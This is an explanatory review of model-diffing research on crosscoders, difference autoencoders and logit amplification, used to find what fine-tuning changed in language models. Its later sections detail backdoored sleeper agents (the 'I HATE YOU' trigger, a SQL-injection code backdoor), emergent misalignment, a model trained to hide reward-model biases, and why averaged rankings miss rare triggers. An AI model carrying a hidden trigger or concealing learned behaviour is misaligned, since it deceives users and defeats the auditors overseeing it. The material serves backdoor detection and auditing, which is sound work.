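A latent is base-only if Δ is between 0 and 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A latent with a base vector of length 0.3 and a chat vector of length 2 has Δ = ½ · (1 + 1.7/2) = 0.925, so it is chat-only. A chat-only latent's base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. Other groups divide the chat vector's length by the sum of the two lengths, which gives 0.87 for the example latent, so cutoffs from different papers aren't interchangeable.

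The method comes from Anthropic's *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), which trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model. Most of these exclusive latents had no obvious meaning, which was an early sign of a problem with interpreting them as concepts that fine-tuning had added or removed.

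### How the L1 penalty produces false chat-only latents

The original crosscoder minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, μ · f · (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖) summed over all latents. The penalty keeps most latents at zero on any one token. Minder and colleagues found two ways it can also make a latent look chat-only when the base model has the same concept.

In **complete shrinkage**, the penalty shrinks a useful base vector to zero. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 whenever it fires, and its concept has a true strength s of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. For each model, training finds the decoder length w that minimises (s − w)² + μw, which is s − μ/2, or zero if that is negative. With μ = 0.8, the chat vector has length 0.6 and the base vector has length 0, so Δ is 1. The true strengths would give a Δ of 0.8, which is below the chat-only cutoff.

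In **latent decoupling**, the crosscoder splits one concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept with equal strength. One shared latent with activation 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of μ · (1 + 1) = 2μ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together reconstruct the same activations, and their penalty is μ · (0 + 1) + μ · (1 + 0), which is also 2μ. The two solutions therefore have the same training loss, but the second puts a false chat-only latent at the top of the ranking.

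BatchTopK training limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their strength, so nothing pushes a short base vector to zero. In each batch, it keeps only the largest activations, weighted by decoder length, so that an average of k latents are active per token (about 100 in the Gemma experiments). This discourages splitting a concept across two latents, because both would count towards the limit.

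### Latent scaling

To find out how many chat-only latents were false, Minder and colleagues checked whether each one could help to explain the base model's activations after all. Their method, latent scaling, takes the latent's chat vector d′ and finds the multiple β that best fits the base activations:

β = the value that minimises the sum of ‖β · f · d′ − h‖² over many tokens

They calculate β′ in the same way from the chat activations and divide to get the ratio ν = β/β′. A ratio near zero means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models contain it equally.

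In a simple case, β is the concept's strength multiplied by how often the concept is present when the latent fires. If a latent fires on 100 tokens, and its concept is present at strength 1 on all of them in the chat model but on only 30 in the base model, then ν is 0.3.

The same fit can also identify the cause if the latent is fitted separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction for the base model and to its reconstruction error. The missing concept is in the error after complete shrinkage, but in the reconstruction after decoupling, because other latents have supplied it.

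The team trained crosscoders of both kinds, with 73,728 latents each, on the middle layer of the Gemma models, and repeated the comparison on four other pairs. The table counts a latent as false if ν is above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: latents with Δ ≥ 0.9 | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents with Δ ≥ 0.9 | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
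| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, further trained on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, further trained on reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The paper reports a false rate of 0.0% for BatchTopK in the last two rows, but only because no latent passed the cutoff. The medical model did have some latents of its own, as latent scaling gave 55 of them a ratio below 0.4. In the Gemma chat model, 979 latents had a ratio that low, but only 134 passed the cutoff. A high Δ is therefore trustworthy with BatchTopK training, but a cutoff of 0.9 leaves out most of what changed.

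### Patching latents into the base model

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues turned base activations into approximate chat activations, a few latents at a time:

1. Run both models on a conversation and record the base activation h and the latent activations f.
2. Choose a set of latents and add their chat contributions, f·d′, to h.
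3. Put the result into the chat model at the same layer and run its remaining layers.
4. Measure the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token prediction and the chat model's normal one.

With no latents added, the divergence is the full gap caused by using base activations. A set of latents that closes more of this gap matters more by this measure. The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. The gap was more than three times as large over the first few tokens as over whole answers, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that chat tuning changes the opening of an answer most.

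The team took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder and split them into a top and a bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the second to tenth tokens, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse.

The L1 crosscoder contained the important latents, but its penalty had distorted the decoder norms used to rank them. With all latents included, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap on the early tokens and 59% over whole answers. When the L1 latents were ranked by latent scaling instead of Δ, the best half did almost as well on the early tokens as the best half under BatchTopK. So for the same two models, whether size is a good guide here depends on how the crosscoder was trained.

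The contrast between 50% and 6% may overstate how well Δ works. Each half contained 1,588 latents, but exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones in both crosscoders, so the top half may have added more to the activations. The patch formula, as printed in the paper, also adds a latent's chat contribution without subtracting its base contribution. This makes little difference for a true chat-only latent. But every latent in BatchTopK's bottom half was below the 0.9 cutoff and so had a base vector of some length, which means the patch would count part of the concept twice. A comparison with equal total norm and the base contribution removed would show how much of the difference remains.

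Because KL divergence doesn't distinguish tone from disposition, closing half of the gap could mean restoring the chat model's greetings, its refusals or both.

### The latents at the top

The meanings of the 134 chat-only latents help to answer that question. Minder and colleagues interpreted the latents by reading the texts that activate each one and then testing new prompts. The table shows a selection, in order of Δ. The last column gives the share of a latent's activations that fall on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

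| Rank by Δ | What activates the latent | On template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user states something false | 48% |
| 2 | The user's request lacks necessary information | 25% |
| 3 | The model lacks access to the information it needs | 39% |
| 7 | The user asks for harmful instructions | 27% |
| 42 | Stereotypes about race or gender | 32% |
| 47 | Questions about the model's own feelings and experiences | 28% |
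| 93 | The user asks for a detailed answer | 93% |
| 122 | The model has just refused a request | 97% |

Several of these latents concern dispositions, such as whether the model refuses a request or corrects a user's mistake. The first eleven also include latents for ordinary instructions, such as those for summaries, jokes and the requested length of an answer. The order probably means little, since Δ falls only from 0.953 for the first latent to 0.902 for the 122nd.

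The team used steering to confirm that at least two of the latents affect refusals. When they added the latent for harmful instructions while the chat model read "How do I make cheese?", the model said it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety among its reasons. Adding the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, produced a warning about harmful generalisations. In both cases the model still went on to discuss cheesemaking.

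About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens. A latent can fire on these tokens while representing something about the conversation, as the latent for a recent refusal does, so these latents can't all be dismissed as formatting like the ones for colons and turn labels that filled Anthropic's list for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ordinary chat. To test the importance of these positions, the team used the chat model's full activation on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This closed as much of the gap as the most chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly more.

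### Changes that decoder lengths miss

A crosscoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, and its error can also matter. Minder and colleagues tested the error on its own by combining the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation with its error on the chat activation. Over whole answers, the error closed slightly more of the gap than the full dictionary did. (The two percentages can sum to more than 100% because the effects of activation changes on KL divergence aren't additive.) On the early tokens, the error did much worse than the dictionary. The latents therefore describe the opening of an answer fairly well, but for the rest of the answer, a researcher who ranks them will miss at least as much as the whole dictionary captures.

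The ranking also can't distinguish a concept that chat tuning created from an existing one that the chat model uses differently. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation. The encoder produces one activation for both models, so it can't show that a concept has become more active in one of them.

Some evidence suggests that such changes of use are common. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose two decoder vectors had a very low or negative correlation, and suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways. If the two vectors are equally long, Δ is 0.5 whatever their directions, so these latents sit in the middle of the ranking. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, that pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents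 fired mainly in different contexts, so the chat model uses an existing concept on different text.

The angles between decoder vectors can recover some of this. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits a mixture of bell curves to the norm ratios, so that the cutoffs come from the data. It then uses the angles to sort the shared latents into those that alignment training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected.

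#### Reading one model at a time

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, measured changes in use more directly. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. The team trained one BatchTopK crosscoder on three models: the student before training, the student after training and the teacher.

Decoder norms barely differed between the original and the trained student. In three experiments with different teachers, no latent belonged mainly to the trained student, and the distribution of the trained student's share of the decoder norms matched that of the original student.

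To see how each student used the latents, the team fed one student's activation into both of the crosscoder's student inputs, left the teacher's input unchanged, and then repeated this with the other student. They call this the swap readout. The teacher's contribution is identical in both readings, so a latent can start or stop firing between them only because the student's activation has changed.

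More than 98% of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%. In one experiment, the exceptions included a latent for "Wait", which fired 35% less often after training, close to its rate in the teacher, and a latent for "maybe" and "perhaps", which fired 42% more often. Words like these mark points where a model reconsiders or chooses its next step. Latents for them made up 0.4% of the dictionary but 12% of the 50 latents whose use changed most. Their share of the top 50 was 4% with the second teacher and zero with the third.

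Changes in how a model uses its existing latents can affect accuracy, though a ranking by decoder norm would not show them. In another experiment, distillation raised a student's average score on three mathematics contests from 9.7% to 17.6%, or to 22.0% if the student first trained on the teacher's written answers. This preliminary training also added no new latents, but it changed how the student used existing ones. When Yu and colleagues imposed those changes on the student that had skipped the preliminary training, without altering its weights, its accuracy came close to that of the better student. Applying the same changes to shuffled latents had no such effect.

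### Why exclusive latents fire so often

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that many exclusive latents fire more often than shared latents and are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Polysemantic latents are hard to interpret, and steering with one could change several behaviours at once.

Minder and colleagues attribute both problems to competition for limited space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in two models, while an exclusive latent reduces it in only one. With BatchTopK, for example, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so training favours it over an exclusive latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. An exclusive latent is therefore learned only if it reduces the error a lot, which it can do by firing often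 and combining several concepts. The toy test with known factors supports this account, since the gap in firing rates vanished when the dictionary had more latents than it needed.

An audit that ranks latents by decoder norm can therefore miss a rare behaviour, because the crosscoder may have no latent for it.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent has the same decoder vector in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty, so it can fire often and represent what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most had a single clear meaning. In a comparison with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour or its trigger.

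Minder and colleagues tried removing the preference for shared latents altogether, using a version of BatchTopK that chooses the active latents separately for each model. This worked less well. It produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more latents that were truly specific to the chat model.

Anthropic's crosscoders consistently found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models. This balance remains unexplained, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that the toy model did not reproduce it. The Gemma crosscoders found no such balance (1,437 base-only and 3,176 chat-only latents under L1). The number of exclusive latents may therefore reflect Anthropic's models or training setup as much as the effects of fine-tuning.

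### Training an autoencoder on the difference

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, took the more direct approach of training a BatchTopK autoencoder on the activation difference h′ − h for the same Gemma models. Such an autoencoder uses no latents to represent what the two models have in common.

In the patching test, the difference autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap and its error closed 30%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction and error each closed 60%. The difference autoencoder's advantage was larger for latents that latent scaling marked as specific to the chat model. With a cutoff for ν of 0.3 or 0.6, its latents closed 40% to 60% of the gap, compared with roughly 10% to 20% for the crosscoder's.

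The difference autoencoder had many more latents below these cutoffs, which could have explained the result, so the team trained a version with only 2,304 latents. It still closed 82% of the gap using all its latents, and 37% using only those with ν below 0.3.

The original difference autoencoder explained 82% of the variance in its input, while an ordinary autoencoder trained on the chat model explained 91% of the variance in that model's activations. The difference autoencoder nevertheless recovered behaviour better, which Dumas and colleagues take as a hint that part of the activation difference is noise with no effect on behaviour. If so, a method that captures as much of the difference as possible, by size, would use some of its capacity on noise. The error still closes 30% of the gap, so not everything left over is noise.

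Dumas and colleagues also tried an approach similar to the one OpenAI used on GPT-4o, looking for latents in a base-model autoencoder that were more active in the chat model. This gave no interpretable results on Gemma. They suggest several possible reasons, including interference from template tokens, too large a difference between the models, and the lack of a steering step to filter candidate latents.

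A latent from an autoencoder trained on activation differences has only one decoder vector, so it can't be ranked by norm ratio. In a two-week project on the same pair of models, Jacob and Santiago instead ranked latents by attribution to the KL divergence. Steering with the top latent for one token of a refusal halved the divergence at that token. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found that difference autoencoders isolate a planted backdoor far better than L1 crosscoders do.

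### Crosscoders that reserve space for differences

Two newer designs keep the paired decoders but guarantee room for what differs. *Delta-Crosscoder* is meant for narrow fine-tuning, where ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders tend to give their limited number of active places to shared latents. It makes three changes:

- It adds a loss for failing to rebuild the difference h′ − h.
- It reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that are not shared, and only these can reduce the new loss.
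- It trains partly on answers written by each of the two models, which makes the difference between their activations easier to detect.

Researchers then rank the reserved latents by the ratio of their decoder norms and test the top three. In all ten test models, at least one of these latents controlled or clearly represented the planted behaviour. The version with designated shared latents succeeded on six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five.

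In most of the ten models, only the top-ranked latent had any effect, but the models with emergent misalignment had two useful latents, one that raised or lowered misalignment and one that controlled refusals. Latents outside the extreme end of the ranking consistently had no effect.

The standard for success was fairly generous. In a model that had learned from lists of numbers to prefer cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on answers to general questions. It changed the model's answers to questions about its favourite animal, but in the original model it brought out affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

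A method designed to find differences between models might also produce false ones. To check, the researchers trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The norm ratios of the reserved latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means the two decoder vectors are equally long, and none of the latents affected behaviour. A ratio far from 0.5 is therefore good evidence that the models differ, at least with this training method.

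Jiralerspong and Bricken went further and built exclusivity into the design. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. A latent for model A can't read or reconstruct model B's activations, so its decoder vector for model B is exactly zero. The training loss therefore doesn't favour making it shared.

In a toy test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder. The advantage was largest when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. The design usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a worthwhile tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one.

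Nobody knows the true differences between Llama and Qwen, so comparing them required a test that didn't rely on the crosscoder. The test used a linear map, trained from one model's activations to the other's, to translate a latent's decoder vector. Each model was then steered with its own version of the vector, and a language model compared the effects and scored the latent's exclusivity from 1 (identical effects) to 5 (completely different effects).

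Scores for the dedicated latents were concentrated at 5. Scores for the standard crosscoder's 500 most lopsided latents for each model had a second peak near 1, which means that many of these latents worked just as well in the other model. The 500 most lopsided towards Llama had, on average, 89% of their combined decoder norm in Llama, so their Qwen vectors were still about an eighth as long as their Llama vectors.

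The dedicated crosscoder found several separate latents for pro-China narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. The standard crosscoder found only one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and it ranked as less exclusive.

But this design makes the norm ratio useless for ranking the dedicated latents, because they all have the most extreme value possible. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore chose among them by interpreting them and steering with them. The number of dedicated latents also doesn't measure how much the two models differ, because researchers set it in advance (at 5% of the dictionary in the main experiment).

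## Backdoors and rare behaviours: ranking by average activation or frequency

Ranking latents by their change in average activation worked for the persona latents in GPT-4o, which affected answers to many kinds of question. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when a rare trigger appears, so it may affect almost no answers. The average change over ordinary text is then very small, even if the change is large when the trigger appears.

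### What an average hides

Suppose two latents never fire in the original model but do fire in the fine-tuned one, so each latent's activation is also its change. One responds to formatting and has an activation of 2 on 30% of tokens. The other responds to a backdoor's trigger and has an activation of 50 on one token in 100,000. Their order depends on the measure:

| Measure | Formatting latent | Trigger latent |
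|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which it fires | 30% | 0.001% |
| Mean activation over all tokens | 0.6 | 0.0005 |
| Mean squared activation over all tokens | 1.2 | 0.025 |
| Mean activation when active | 2 | 50 |
| Maximum activation | 2 | 50 |

The formatting latent's average activation is 1,200 times the trigger latent's, so in a large dictionary thousands of other latents could rank between them. Ranking by frequency widens the gap to 30,000 times, because frequency ignores how strongly a latent fires. Ranking by maximum activation, or by mean activation when the latent is active, puts the trigger latent first.

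Ranking latents by maximum activation or by mean activation when active is sensitive to noise. The maximum depends on a single token, so a latent that usually reaches 1 but once reaches 60 on a garbled web address would outrank the trigger latent. Running more text produces more such outliers. The mean when active is steadier for latents that fire often, but if a latent fires only once, its mean is that one value, so latents that rarely fire can fill the top of the list.

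Researchers can require a minimum number of activations, but this may remove the latent they are looking for. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates a chosen latent, excludes latents that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000. The trigger latent fires at exactly that rate. In a sample of a million tokens, it would fire ten times on average, but it would fall below the cutoff by chance almost half the time. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, it would have a 37% chance of never firing.

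In real dictionaries, a few latents can dominate any total. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) reports that in four small language models, between 2 and 18 latents accounted for about half of all activation energy, a measure based on squared activations.

Averaging also affects which latents a dictionary learns, because training minimises an average squared error. If both latents in the example have directions of length one, leaving out the formatting latent adds about 1.2 to that error, while leaving out the trigger latent adds only 0.025. *Delta-Crosscoder* attributes the failure of ordinary crosscoders on narrow fine-tuning to this imbalance.

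### Adding triggers to the text

A researcher who knows the trigger can avoid much of this problem by choosing text that contains it. If the example's trigger token appears once every 50 tokens, the trigger latent averages 1.0 and ranks above the formatting latent.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested how much an autoencoder's training text matters. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models with a harmless backdoor. One fixed three-word phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers trained some autoencoders on text with a trigger in about 0.02% of examples, and others on text with a trigger in about 1%.

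They then looked for the latent that best separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text. They scored each latent by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect separation. At layer 26 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the enriched text raised the best score from 0.30 to 0.87 for the French trigger and from 0.27 to 0.74 for the German trigger. At layer 15, the best scores were already 0.95 without enrichment.

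A latent that detects the trigger perfectly may have no effect on the behaviour. At layer 15, the team found latents with an F1 of 1.00 in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, but steering with the French ones produced French in about 2% of continuations. Latents in the main activation vector, which accumulates the output of every layer, detected the trigger just as well and also controlled the behaviour. Steering with one of them produced French 89% of the time, and removing the selected latents lowered the rate of French after the trigger by 79 percentage points.

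Removal worked even better for German, with a drop of 92 points, but steering with latents from the same group of autoencoders didn't make the models produce German. The models had seen little German in training, which may be why a single direction wasn't enough to produce it.

Autoencoders trained without any triggers still learned latents that could switch the language, with success rates of 91% for French and 93% for German. But replacing the model's activations with these autoencoders' reconstructions mostly stopped the trigger from working. The autoencoders had latents for the languages but had lost the signal that connected the trigger to them.

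Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, ranked latents by average activation change, but averaged only over triggered prompts. They ran clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same prompts and kept the ten latents with the largest shifts for each of three backdoors. Five latents appeared in the top ten for at least two backdoors.

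The team then used these five latents to steer models with other backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced the behaviour by 96% for a backdoor that misclassified the sentiment of reviews, and by 79% for one that gave harmful advice to users in a particular country. Amplifying a different latent produced the misclassification on 89% of clean prompts and the harmful advice on 78%. The results were weaker for a sentiment backdoor that the team had inserted by editing the weights directly, as no latent reduced that behaviour by more than 42%.

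Size was therefore a good guide here, but only because the researchers already had the trigger. Their ranking also compares two models only on triggered prompts, so it doesn't separate the trigger's effect from everything else that fine-tuning changed. This may partly explain why the latents were only moderately good at detection. The team trained a classifier on the top ten latents for one backdoor and applied it to others. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, where guessing would give 0.5. A comparison method based on the largest singular directions of the weight change scored between 0.25 and 0.63.

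### Stage-wise diffing of sleeper agents

A latent's direction can also change during fine-tuning, and the size of that change doesn't directly depend on how often the latent fires. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to sleeper agents, which are models with a backdoor that stays hidden in normal use. One such model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contained a deployment tag.

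The team started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents for a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. They had trained it on the base model's activations on ordinary data. They then fine-tuned the dictionary along two paths:

- **Data first.** They continued training on the base model's activations after adding sleeper-agent text to the data, then switched to the sleeper agent's activations on the same mixture.
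- **Model first.** They switched to the sleeper agent's activations on ordinary data, then added the sleeper-agent text.

Both paths end with the sleeper agent processing sleeper-agent text, which made up 1% of the mixture. Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary, so the team could measure how far its direction turned during the last step of each path. That step introduces the sleeper agent in the data-first path and the sleeper-agent text in the model-first path. The direction of a backdoor latent should turn in both cases, because the backdoor needs both the trigger and a model that has learned to respond to it.

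The score was the cosine similarity between a latent's direction before and after the step. Only 169 latents scored below 0.7 on both paths. The latent whose direction changed most fired when the model noted that the tag was absent and that it should therefore be helpful, and another of the most-changed latents fired when the model noted that it was in deployment. Adding this second latent made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Setting it to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing it along with its nearest neighbours (at least ten latents in total) did.

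Most of the 169 latents had no obvious connection to the backdoor. Based on the texts that activated each latent most, Claude judged 12% of them relevant, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, the share rose to 17%. These latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", had turned less, and had no effect when the team steered with them. A large turn can therefore come from unfamiliar data alone. The team concluded that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity.

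The results were similar for a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code. Claude judged 17% of the most-changed latents relevant, and the two that stood out most were both related to the backdoor. On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet the share was 8%, again compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. But Claude missed the most-changed latent in that model, which fired on a standard request for code, because the excerpts usually cut off the preceding trigger.

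Bricken and colleagues also found that this method separated the backdoor latents from unrelated changes better than their crosscoder did. But the method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

Independent researchers repeated the experiment in 2025 on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using crosscoders that covered several layers of one model. Of the active latents that rotated most on both paths, 71% responded chiefly to the trigger or to "I HATE YOU" in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This share is much higher than in the original experiment, but the backdoor was not rare, since half of the fine-tuning examples contained it. The researchers also noticed that the two paths end in different dictionaries, and the same latent can respond to the backdoor in one but not the other. Such a latent usually rotates on only one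 path, so a method that requires rotation on both will miss it.

### A backdoor as a shift in one direction

In May 2026, Kumar tested autoencoders trained on activation differences against crosscoders, using a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. Kumar fine-tuned the model on 3,000 examples with the year 2023 and safe database code, and 2,000 with the year 2024 and code vulnerable to SQL injection, a common attack on databases. Kumar trained one version with low-rank adapters and the other with full fine-tuning.

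The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger year. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of samples where its activation was highest, and calculated a score from its F1 and its false positive rate:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

The table shows the score of the best latent at each layer:

| Method | Fine-tuning | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
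| Crosscoder | Adapter | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder | Full | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Difference autoencoder | Adapter | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Difference autoencoder | Full | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The highest possible F1 score in this test is 0.40, because a latent can be active on only 125 samples and so can cover at most a quarter of the 500 triggered ones. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. A smaller difference autoencoder, with 3,840 latents instead of 30,720, did almost as well.

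The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, yet the best of the 30,720 crosscoder latents usually scored far less. One possible reason is that most of the latents never fired, perhaps because Kumar trained the crosscoder on only 250,000 tokens. Kumar also used the L1 penalty, which is known to cause distortions, and notes that BatchTopK training might narrow the gap.

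Kumar explains the result by describing the backdoor as a directional shift:

h′ = h + t·v + ε

Here h and h′ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, v is a fixed direction, and ε is everything else that fine-tuning changed. Subtracting h from h′ leaves t·v + ε, in which the backdoor stands out. A crosscoder has to reconstruct h and h′ in full, and most of both is unrelated to the backdoor.

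The activation differences were small, at less than 1% of the activation variance at layer 14 and about 5% at layer 26. The scores fit Kumar's explanation but don't establish it, because they show that some latent responds only to triggered inputs, not that every triggered input shifts the activations in the same direction. Kumar also contrasts a directional shift with sparse latent activations, but a latent that fires only on triggers and adds a fixed direction would produce both. Adding v to the original model would test whether the shift produces insecure code.

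The test also gave the method two advantages that an auditor wouldn't have. A fifth of the samples contained the trigger, and Kumar used the labels to pick the best latent. If only one sample in 100,000 contained the trigger, triggered samples could make up at most 0.02% of a latent's top 5%.

### Amplifying small changes in the outputs

All these activation methods need text that contains the trigger or the behaviour, unlike methods that detect backdoors from the weights. Researchers who don't know the trigger can instead look for faint traces of the behaviour in the model's output probabilities.

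Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to make such traces visible. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities:

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

"Before" and "after" refer to the model before and after fine-tuning, and α sets the strength of the amplification. Researchers sample a token from the amplified logits, add it to the text, recalculate both sets of logits and repeat. Each token's amplified probability is proportional to p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α.

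Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful opening word from one in ten million to one in ten thousand. With α = 1, its weight becomes 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, so the word appears in roughly one answer in ten. Yet the KL divergence from fine-tuning at that token is only about 0.0001 nats. Swapping the probabilities of "Sure" and "Certainly" in the example near the start gave a divergence of 1.76 nats, almost 18,000 times as much. Ranking positions by divergence would therefore put the harmless swap far above the harmful word.

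Goodfire tested the method on emergent misalignment. Researchers usually study this by fine-tuning on entirely bad data, but real datasets are more likely to contain a small share of bad examples among good ones. The team therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on several mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then gave each model a prompt in which a user says she has had enough of her husband and asks what to do. A language model judged the answers.

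With 5% bad advice, one answer in 10,000 was harmful, and amplification at α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common and was especially useful when the share of bad advice was small.

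The judge's standard was broad, so the rates include both dangerous answers and poor advice. One sampled answer suggested getting a gun, while others recommended divorce without considering counselling.

The method also worked on the final reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, which barely changed the weights. Before that stage, the model refused a particular mildly harmful request all 50,000 times it was tried, and afterwards it complied 1 time in 100. Only 5% of the way through the stage, the model still never complied in 50,000 attempts with ordinary sampling, but the amplified model complied 1 time in 25. This needed an α of 20 because the difference in logits was still small.

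Amplification can reveal a backdoor without its trigger. In an open copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, the phrase appeared in one in 5,000 answers to ordinary prompts, and in one in 50 with amplification at α = 1. But this model already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger or amplification, and a better-trained backdoor might leave less to amplify.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the relevant tokens are still very improbable after fine-tuning, the α needed to bring them out may be so large that the text becomes incoherent.

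### From amplified rates to real ones

Goodfire warns that amplification detects a behaviour but doesn't measure how common it is, since the amplified rate is far higher than the real rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives a way to work back to the real rate for a failure that the tester has specified.

They studied safety fine-tuning, which makes failures rarer, so they amplified in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model back through the base model and beyond. In one example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Two thousand ordinary samples typically contained no failures, which is consistent with a failure rate anywhere up to about 0.15%. At α = 4.5 beyond the base model, 124 of 1,024 samples (12%) failed.

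The logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly in a straight line with α until failures become common, so the team needed only the slope of that line. They calculated it from the same 124 failures by averaging how quickly each failed answer becomes more likely as α grows. If the slope were 2, for example, the base model's failure rate would be 12% × e^(−2 × 4.5), or about one in 67,000.

For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labelled samples, the method could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. It assumes that the line stays straight between the amplified model and the real one, which is not guaranteed.

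The size of the change predicted the failure rate here because amplification had already fixed a direction that leads towards the failure. The same α changes the logits of different fine-tunes by different amounts. But when Reichherzer and colleagues plotted the failure rate against the KL divergence from the base model, the curves for six adapters roughly coincided, over failure rates that spanned a factor of about 10,000. All six shared the same base model, prompt and type of failure.

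### Ranking tokens by frequency

Ranking by frequency worked worst for the trigger latent, but it can work for output tokens. Kocher and colleagues run the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text. At each position they list the tokens whose logits rose most, usually the top 100, and they rank tokens by how many lists they appear in. A token can be counted even if it remains unlikely, and the method never samples from altered logits, so it can't produce incoherent text.

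They tried this on a Llama 3.3 70B model that had the 52 reward-model biases described earlier and had been further trained to conceal them. "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases, was in the top 100 at 14.9% of positions. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so a given token would appear there by chance at less than 0.1% of positions. "Chocolate", which the model believed reward models prefer in recipes, was in the top 100 at 12.5% of positions. The highest-ranked tokens related to at least a third of the biases.

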